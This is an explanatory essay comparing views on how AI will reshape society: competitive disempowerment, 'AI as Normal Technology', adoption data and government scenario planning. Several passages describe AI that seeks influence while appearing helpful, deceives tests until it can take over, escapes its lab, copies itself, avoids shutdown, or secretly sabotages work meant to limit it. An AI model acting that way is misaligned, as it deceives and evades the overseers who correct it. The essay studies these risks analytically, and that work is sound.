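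Shared power may stop anyone from fixing one set of values forever, but it doesn't ensure that later values will be good. Hanson expected competition to keep changing what people and machines care about. For instance, copies of human minds running on computers might be only mildly upset by death if many other recent copies of them were still alive. Yudkowsky asked what would be left in such a future that anyone today would value. Hanson said that he was describing the world as it is, not as he wanted it to be, and that this particular change didn't seem terrible to him.

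### The fear that competition will push people aside

Two coffee importers each sell a sack for $100 and spend $95 to supply it. Both buy an AI that chooses suppliers and sets prices. With managers approving its decisions, the AI lowers each firm's costs to $90 a sack. One firm then drops the approvals, gets its costs down to $86 and cuts its price to $88. The other firm can drop its approvals too, match the price and lose $2 on every sack, or close. Its managers may be right to want the approvals, but in a few years all the surviving importers will have dropped them.

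*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes where this could lead. AI is good at improving whatever people can measure, so the importer's system pursues profit and customer ratings. At first it raises them by improving the coffee, but later it raises them further by making complaints hard to file and influencing regulators. When AI runs most organisations this way, the figures look excellent while people understand less and less of what is happening and gradually lose the ability to change course.

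The essay's second half describes a more violent failure. Training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since appearing helpful is a good way to gain influence. These systems behave well until a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, makes a few of them fail. Those failures push other automated systems into unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too, until people can't recover control. This can happen even if no single AI dominates and the systems never planned it together.

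Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a story without that sudden ending in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021):

1. Companies buy AI tools that do the work of managers, and the most automated companies win business because they negotiate and deliver faster.
2. These companies trade more and more with one another. The coffee importer's AI now deals with an automated shipping line, which buys from an automated shipyard.
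3. Together they come to produce everything they need, including their own machines, without help from companies that people run.
4. People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.
5. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air.

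Critch wanted to draw attention to the process rather than any particular agent in it. If one importer replaced its AI with a more considerate one, that importer would lose customers to its competitors, and the process would continue.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from companies to culture and government. The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but institutions also depend on people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Whatever its owners' attitudes, a business that ignored both workers and customers would soon fail.

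AI could remove that need. The importer's former staff can no longer strike, and they have less money to spend, so other businesses cater to them less. The government gets its revenue from taxing AI companies instead of wages, so it has less reason to listen to former workers. The companies spend part of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws help them automate further. Young people see no point in learning the coffee trade, so soon hardly anybody could take the work back.

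People may grow richer as they lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If people's total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall from 60% to 1.2%. Nearly all economic activity would then serve some purpose other than providing for people. In absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities. Neither outcome requires an AI to disobey anyone. The importer's system may do exactly what the importer asks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions isn't enough.

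### Whether people would step in

One objection is that people would notice a slide towards catastrophe and act to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a society that meets the danger without meaningful opposition. Jedlička cites Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, who compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Past technologies provoked opposition as well as enthusiasm, and people's reactions affected what happened next.

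A law requiring every coffee importer to have managers approve important decisions looks like a simple remedy. Because all importers would face the same rule, the careful firm would no longer lose customers by being careful, and most of the pressure to drop the approvals would go away. Governments already deal with child labour and pollution this way.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on different institutions reinforce one another. Voters would have to pass the law while companies with growing profits lobbied against it and shaped the news that voters read. Importers in other countries would also have to obey it, or the business would move abroad. These pressures could make resistance fail, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that they must. The outcome depends largely on whether people act before they lose their bargaining power, and rising incomes might make them slow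 to do so. But sudden mass job losses could lead them to protest while employers and governments still needed them.

Jedlička doesn't expect such resistance to be peaceful or orderly. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off political conflict before the AI exists. The paper calls such a break a social singularity. It could halt the gradual loss of influence or lead to something worse.

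Owners as well as voters might step in. The importer's shareholders can still dismiss its directors or switch off its AI, even if that costs them money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might go on benefiting through the shares they own, but doubt that owners could closely oversee systems that work so fast and at such a scale. If owners did manage it, some people would still control the AI, but everyone without shares would depend on those owners or on a government that could still tax the owners.

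## The case that AI will spread slowly and stay manageable

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have decades to step in, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to transform the economy as those did, over decades, with people and organisations staying in control. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

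### Invention, products and adoption

The essay divides AI progress into four stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion takes many such decisions and may also require new laws and new ways of organising work. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention but may do little for the later stages.

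Electricity is the main precedent, and the economic historian Paul David explained why factories took so long to benefit from it. Owners who simply switched to electric power gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to work out these changes by trial and error, and better generators would not have removed that need.

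Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most ran on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

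Developers also learn more slowly where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't test the cars on difficult roads until they had coped with easier ones. And much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

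### Expecting powerful AI and slow change

The case for slow spread doesn't require AI to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. Narayanan went further in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepting that today's models may already be good enough to transform the economy. He expects the transformation to take a couple of decades, while people make AI more reliable, connect it to existing systems and change the rules that limit its use. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2028 and still expect most hospitals in 2035 to work much as they do now.

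Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median dates for the two were 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become superintelligent in the sense that worries MIRI. They argue that people owe their power over the world mostly to knowledge and tools, and that AI is one of those tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They expect AI to win easily in only a few areas, such as chess, where speed is decisive. In many others, they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible. For example, no AI, however intelligent, could predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast.

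### Control through ordinary institutions

MIRI assumes that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so it concentrates on the AI's goals. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that capabilities may increase indefinitely but holds that people can stop capable systems from gaining too much power. It proposes methods from accident prevention and computer security rather than having a person approve every decision, which would cancel most of the benefit of automation. The approvals would also become a formality or, as with the coffee importers, rivals without them would win. If a hospital let an AI pay its bills, it could give the AI access to a single account, block payments above a daily limit, make every payment reversible for a week and have an auditor check a sample. These measures would limit the damage even if the AI had the wrong goals.

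Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such measures mostly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where companies can make others bear the cost of accidents, they may compete by cutting corners, as they once did in mining and meatpacking. Regulation then has to remove the incentive. Social media is a less encouraging precedent, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media in this way. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although fear of a rival's weapons is one of the main reasons a state might hand decisions to AI too soon.

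The essay argues that organisations will give AI important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because somebody had asked for them quickly, for example, would soon be switched off. This argument answers the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, but it is weaker against MIRI's fear of a system that behaves well until it can take over, because such a system would pass the early tests. The essay treats deception as an engineering problem and points out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to detect lies. Whether those methods will keep working on much more capable systems is an open empirical question.

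The economic and safety arguments are largely independent, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. A reader could accept that hospitals will adopt AI slowly and still think a laboratory might lose control of an AI system.

### How fast AI is spreading

Counts of users can overstate how much people use AI. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI made an assisted hour about 25% more productive, so the overall gain was small because people used AI so little. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. These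 figures predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of how slowly adoption began than of how fast it is going now.

The evidence on whether AI speeds up its users has changed since 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both results were compatible with no effect. But many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the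 follow-up probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most.

Even a large speed-up in coding may not shrink the workforce. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, a team could do one and a half times as much work. Cheaper software might then create enough new demand to keep the whole team busy.

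The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with slow change, because it tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. Evaluators count how often an agent's finished work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high. The index is much less open to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 criticism that AI scores well on exam-like tests because those tests leave out the messy parts of real jobs.

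Still, the index measures what agents can do, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers. A client who can't tell in advance which 41% of projects will succeed must check all of them. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that is right 70% of the time. A company can automate seven tasks out of ten if the agent always succeeds on those seven, but it can't safely automate any of them if the agent fails at random on 30% of attempts at every task. To measure reliability, his team tested whether models released by three leading companies over about two years gave consistent results, coped with small changes, detected their own failures and avoided disastrous errors. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

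Employment figures from 2026 are mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount shows no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Damage to some groups with little change overall is roughly what slow diffusion would look like, but the first years of a much faster change might look the same.

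Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon make them unnecessary. He also says that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, but the 2025 essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

### If capability leaps inside a laboratory

All these measures cover AI that people outside the laboratories already use, so they could stay unremarkable until shortly before a huge change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, but can't replace his video editor. But AI research has many measurable targets, and AI learns that kind of work well.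 Patel expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would be as generally capable as people, and could perhaps learn a company's unwritten habits as a new employee does. Much of the slow work of adapting AI to each workplace would then disappear.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show they will stay gradual or that AI resembles past technologies.

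Narayanan replied to this kind of argument in his July keynote by separating four achievements, none of which guarantees the others: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A very capable AI could propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials might still need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. He expects self-improvement to help most with qualities that are easy to measure, such as speed, and least with creativity and judgement. His collaborators have begun to test this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to tackle the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run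 checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

Over time the authors have given self-improvement more weight. Their 2025 guide mostly set it aside, conceding in a footnote that it would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will track progress towards self-improvement to give early warning. The paper also said that pointing to a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. If drug trials take too long, the next step is to ask whether simulations or better rules could shorten them. But if AI helps people remove bottlenecks, change could come sooner than electricity's history suggests.

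Narayanan's reply is more convincing about the economy than about safety. Clinical trials would delay a cure but not an AI that escaped from the company that built it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken loose inside OpenAI, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them, which counts against the guide's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed. Still, the kind of security the authors recommend, with tight limits on what each program can reach, is a sensible defence against such an attack.

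### What would count against the view

The essay predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It also calls the speed of adoption in high-stakes work a key measure to watch. The technology publisher O'Reilly suggests other measures, including whether AI's success in coding carries over to fields such as medicine and law.

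| Part of the view | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| High-stakes uses spread slowly | Within a few years, many hospitals and banks let AI make important decisions without human review |
| AI's success in coding is a special case | Agents do equally well in medicine, law and science |
| AI alone won't far outperform people using AI | AI clearly beats trained teams at political forecasting, or talks people into acting against their interests |
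| Ordinary safeguards are enough | An AI passes its tests, then gets round audits and access limits and causes lasting harm |
| Self-improvement won't sweep away outside bottlenecks | A leap inside a laboratory leads within a year or two to mass layoffs in many industries |

This view is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think it depends too much on human choices, and they call their central claim almost a tautology. Another five years of modest productivity figures would fit both their account and a world in which the leap hadn't happened yet. Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories, and whether the gains carry over to other work, could distinguish between the two sooner.

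## The case for planning across several futures

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035, but scenario planners describe several possible versions of it and look for plans that would work in most of them. A health ministry that must decide this year whether to sign a ten-year contract for diagnostic AI won't know by then whether Yudkowsky, Hanson or Narayanan is right, but it can consider how the contract would turn out in each case.

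### Why a forecast date is not enough

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues argued that no forecast of AGI is reliable enough to be the only basis for a plan. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of predictions a year and soon learns whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. People who forecast AGI get no such feedback, because it hasn't arrived. Someone good at predicting next year's AI test scores may still be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. One analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier forecasts that had already failed.

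Most of the influential forecasting models come from one person or a small team, and outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results. Some depend on estimates of how much computing the human brain does, which differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that the chip industry planned around. A forecast of AGI by 2028 could likewise attract investment that brings AGI closer.

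Sarma and colleagues still find forecasts useful. They treat the growth in computing power, the amount invested and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates as robust signals, but put little weight on any particular date. They argue that planners should use forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, as military planners do. Armed forces plan for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 even if they think it unlikely, because it would do so much damage. They look for situations that are plausible and serious and that nobody has properly prepared for, and AGI within a few years fits that description.

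The comparison has limits. An officer planning for Taiwan knows how wide the strait is and roughly how many ships each side has, whereas somebody planning for AGI must guess what it will be able to do. Governments also can't afford to prepare for every possible disaster, so they must judge which ones are likely enough to justify the money. But a rough judgement is often enough. Suppose a backup system would cost a health service £10 million and save it £500 million if its AI supplier cut it off. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 2%. Disagreement among forecasters doesn't affect the decision if their estimates range from 5% to 40%, but it does if they range from 0.1% to 10%.

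Officials also need to know what their own choices would affect. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change if investment fell or two governments reached an agreement.

They also warn against tying an automatic response to each of the triggers they suggest for revisiting a plan. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a threshold means even as AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. So a trigger should start a review. The drawback is that reviewers can explain away one warning after another, which an automatic response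 would prevent.

Sarma and colleagues consider arguments for and against governments preparing for the earliest plausible date for AGI. The argument for it is that being unprepared could be disastrous, while preparing too early only wastes some money. But money spent on a distant danger isn't available for present ones, and rules written too soon may protect large companies from smaller competitors. Taken far enough, the argument could also justify almost any spending on safety. Sarma and colleagues prefer investments that will be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government staff who can test AI systems. They concede that many of these preparations won't be ready if AGI comes within one to four years, as the leaders of some AI companies expect.

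### Nuclear war and the price of oil

Modern scenario planning began with the study of nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start and what would happen next. No one could learn from experience how such a war would go, and Kahn thought that refusing to imagine it would leave leaders unprepared. Critics replied that calm descriptions of nuclear war made it seem more acceptable. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

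The oil company Shell brought the method into business. In the early 1970s its planner Pierre Wack found that managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. A first set of scenarios changed few decisions, because managers learned little from it except that the future was uncertain. Wack's team then showed them the good reasons oil-producing countries had to limit supply, and what Shell would have to do if they did. In late 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell is widely thought to have coped better than its rivals because its managers had already thought about such a shock.

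### How 32 futures became five

The British government applied a more systematic version of the method to AI. For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It started with 27 open questions about AI, such as whether AI would improve itself and whether the supply of chips would hold up, and grouped them under five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both very important and very uncertain. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030.

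| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and works under human oversight | Early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership and access | Mainly big technology companies own AI | Many small developers build AI and run it themselves |
| Safety | Safety measures keep up with the technology | AI runs some critical systems although its safety is in doubt |
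| Use | AI plays a small part in daily life, and people distrust it | AI is part of daily life, and people mostly welcome it |
| Geopolitics | Countries withhold resources and make conflicting rules | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 possible combinations. Planners can reduce that number with morphological analysis, a technique that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. They check whether each pair of outcomes could occur together, and if a pair could not, they can remove every future that contains it.

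For example, the experts thought that countries would find it hard to cooperate on AI if anyone could get hold of it. Suppose the planners conclude that open access and close cooperation can't go together. The other three factors can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, so ruling out this pair removes eight futures and leaves 24. The experts also thought that people and businesses would be more likely to use AI that had proved safe. Suppose the planners also rule out heavy use of unsafe AI. Eight of the original futures include it, but two of those are already gone, so this removes six more and leaves 18.

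This shows that the technique is both powerful and risky. Governments racing each other might well use unsafe AI heavily, as they do in one of the scenarios GO-Science published in 2026. Planners who treat what tends not to happen as impossible may rule out the future they most need to prepare for.

GO-Science ended up with 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full story for each of the final five. The stories leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a proposed policy and see what difference it makes.

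### The 2026 scenarios

In June 2026, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced the first set. It kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth, AI's effect on jobs, because companies can use AI heavily without replacing many workers. It also scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. In the table, a low score for distribution means that a few companies and countries control the best AI, and a high score for security means that AI stays under human control and its misuse does little harm.

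| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | Progress slows, and AI changes less than people expected |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Progress slows, but powerful AI is available to almost anyone, including criminals |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms |
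| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | AI can do most remote work and replaces many workers, while two American companies dominate |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and secretly resists control |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is much better than it was in mid-2026. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work and producing new ideas. In the next two scenarios, it can do most of what a remote worker does, which is close to AGI. In Take-Off, AI comes close to superintelligence after it begins to automate AI research and each improvement speeds up the next.

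How things turn out depends on more than capability. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. But in Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly match the best private ones. This gives both businesses and attackers cheap AI. Operators occasionally lose control of an AI system, which then copies itself, gathers resources and avoids shutdown. So GO-Science thinks a loss of control is plausible even without AGI.

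Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score, so a minister who knew how capable AI would be in 2030 still wouldn't know which of the two to expect. In Augmented Growth, the law, people's preferences and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks, and companies use AI mainly to produce more. Dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, companies use AI to replace staff, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. The AI mostly does what its operators want, but they overrule it less and less.

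In Take-Off, the American government and its leading companies run the best AI together. The government uses it first, its closest allies get limited access some months later, and the public gets systems about six months behind. China is close behind, and the race leads both countries to neglect safety. The leading system developed hidden goals during training. It runs critical systems and quietly sabotages work that might limit its freedom, while people approve recommendations they barely understand.

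None of the five scenarios ends in 2030 with one agent holding decisive power. Even in Take-Off, the United States and China face each other as tensely as in the Cold War. The scenarios therefore give officials little help with the four futures, of the eight set out at the start, in which one agent wins. The security score also combines two problems, people losing control of AI and people using AI to do harm. Loss of control calls for better ways to correct and stop AI systems, while misuse can arise when an AI does exactly what a criminal tells it to.

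### Testing a plan against all five

Suppose the British health service is considering a ten-year contract with one American company for AI that reads medical scans, with a doctor approving every result.

- **Slow Burn:** Companies compete on price, so the health service would soon be paying too much.
- **Open Frontier:** Hospitals could run a good open-weight model themselves, but frequent cyberattacks would threaten whichever system they chose.
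- **Augmented Growth:** The contract works well. Computing power is scarce, so a supplier that guarantees access is worth having.
- **Transformation Economy:** The company has only one serious rival and can ask almost any price when the contract comes up for renewal.
- **Take-Off:** American officials decide who gets the best systems, and doctors who approve results they don't understand offer little protection.

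The contract does well in only one of the five. A shorter contract would help in at least three, and so would the right to change suppliers. If doctors regularly practised reading scans without AI, hospitals could also keep working after a cyberattack or a cut-off. GO-Science calls this kind of comparison stress testing. It also recommends backcasting, in which officials work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, and it suggests adding sudden shocks to each scenario, such as the discovery that safety checks everybody relied on do not work.

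The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them beyond 2030, and interviewed doctors, regulators and others about what each would mean for patients and staff. It took highly capable AI for granted and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, which amounts to a forecast on the most disputed question. Sarma and colleagues say that preparing for harder situations often helps in easier ones, so the department's plans might still hold up if progress slowed. But Open Frontier, one of the dropped scenarios, wouldn't be easier for a hospital, because its cyberattacks are much worse than Augmented Growth's, even though its AI is less capable.

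### A finer set of questions

CFG published five scenarios of its own in July 2025, using the same technique with more precise questions. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Others are whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful AI. An outsider could check most of these answers, whereas two people might disagree about whether the world should score 2 or 3 for security on the British scale.

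Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations, and removing one pair of answers removes 128 of them. CFG explains several of its removals, and its reasons differ in strength:

- An American company can't be a year ahead of every competitor while the United States is less than a year ahead of China. This is close to a matter of logic, though at one point CFG's text mistakenly describes a narrow American lead as one of at least a year.
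- CFG rules out an all-out AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI has already sped up AI research. This is a judgement about politics, and it could be wrong. Governments might race because they expect such a speed-up, just as Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could start a conflict before the AI exists.
- CFG leaves out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It doesn't think these futures unlikely, only less useful to policymakers.

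The last choice makes the final set look more dangerous than the full range of possibilities. An official who read only the finished scenarios might conclude that open-weight models always lead to disaster. CFG admits that people differ about what is plausible, and it asked outside experts to challenge its choices.

It also left decisive strategic advantage off its list of nine, on the grounds that superintelligence could probably provide one. This omission favors one side of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, since several rivals might reach superintelligence at about the same time, in which case none of them might have a decisive advantage. The assumption is easy to miss because it is made before any scenarios are written.

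Planners can also build a set of scenarios around one concern. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has published a scenario exercise about Canada's national security. Hospital managers and intelligence officers have different concerns, so they may need different scenarios even if they agree about how AI will develop.

### Objections and replies

GO-Science gave the British scenarios no probabilities and says that estimating them was outside its remit. Critics can object that this gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. Planners reply that scenarios are meant to find a plan's weak points, and that if someone labelled one of the five the most likely, officials would ignore the other four. Kahn could have made the same case for studying a nuclear war he hoped would never happen.

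The reply works for cheap precautions, such as a shorter contract, but not for expensive ones that help in only one scenario. Judgements about likelihood also enter the analysis anyway. GO-Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated until 2030, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely than some other scenarios. Giving rough probability ranges and noting who disagrees would let readers challenge such judgements.

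A vote among experts may favour futures that already seem familiar. GO-Science asked for variety rather than likelihood, which should have helped, and it added a list of "wildcards", radical events that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. One was an AI that improved itself until it surpassed everyone at everything. The experts had thought of this future but had not made it a main scenario. Two and a half years later, something close to it had become one of the five main scenarios. CFG chose its final scenarios by discussion instead of a vote, but it also compared notes with other groups writing about the future of AI. AI 2027, a detailed story of a single future, came from one of those groups. Groups that read and criticise one another's drafts may catch mistakes, or they may come to share the same blind spots.

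The British set, by contrast, includes too little policy. GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the British government would do nothing before 2030. But officials need a scenario without a retraining programme to judge what one would achieve, just as a medical trial needs patients who don't get the drug. The omission matters more for jobs in Britain than for the speed of AI progress, which depends mostly on the United States and China. The mass unemployment in Transformation Economy results partly from the assumption that the British government does not respond to it. Officials who want to know how bad the outcome would be need to add the government's likely response themselves.

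The first set also aged quickly. GO-Science developed it in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. Meanwhile, the length of software task that the best AI could finish about half the time rose 180-fold, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to METR figures cited by GO-Science. The 2024 report had warned that parts of it might soon be out of date, and planners can fairly say that the five uncertainties outlasted the scenarios.

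Some of the changes, however, came from GO-Science's own revisions rather than from events. Take-Off grew mainly out of an earlier scenario called AI on a Knife Edge. The safety score fell from 4 to 1, partly because GO-Science decided that the old score didn't fit the story and partly because it merged in a second, more dangerous scenario. A department that had relied on the old score would have tested its plans against much safer AI than the story described. Planners can reduce this problem by publishing faster, setting a date for the next revision and testing old plans against the new scenarios.

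There is little evidence that scenario planning leads to better decisions. Shell's success is one famous case, and we are less likely to hear about companies whose scenarios made no difference. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its scenarios and keep asking for them, which shows that officials find them helpful. Its account of the health department's work explains the method in detail but doesn't identify a decision that changed as a result. A better test would be to give the same problem to two similar groups of officials, only one of which had worked through the scenarios, and then see whose plan worked better after a surprise that neither group had seen.

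## AI 2027 as a single detailed scenario, and its record

GO-Science and CFG each described five futures, but the AI Futures Project put most of its effort into one, in enough detail for readers to check it month by month. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence about two and a half years later. Unlike most scenarios, it was offered as a prediction.

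### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In it he correctly predicted American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs, but he also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop war games and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing a disastrous ending, they wrote a more hopeful one that branches from the same crisis.

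Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team finished its forecast of computing power early and put the numbers straight into the story. The forecast of when AI would automate coding came later, and he said the team used it mostly to explain dates it had already chosen, because moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. So the dates rest more on Kokotajlo's judgement than on the published model.

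The team also couldn't just pick the most likely event each month. That method would always leave out a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month, even though such a shock has about a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. Lifland thinks the scenario probably has too few surprises.

### From automated coding to a vote

OpenBrain uses each AI system to speed up research on the next.

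| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Algorithmic progress compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | 4 times |
| August 2027 | AI does most of the research | 25 times |
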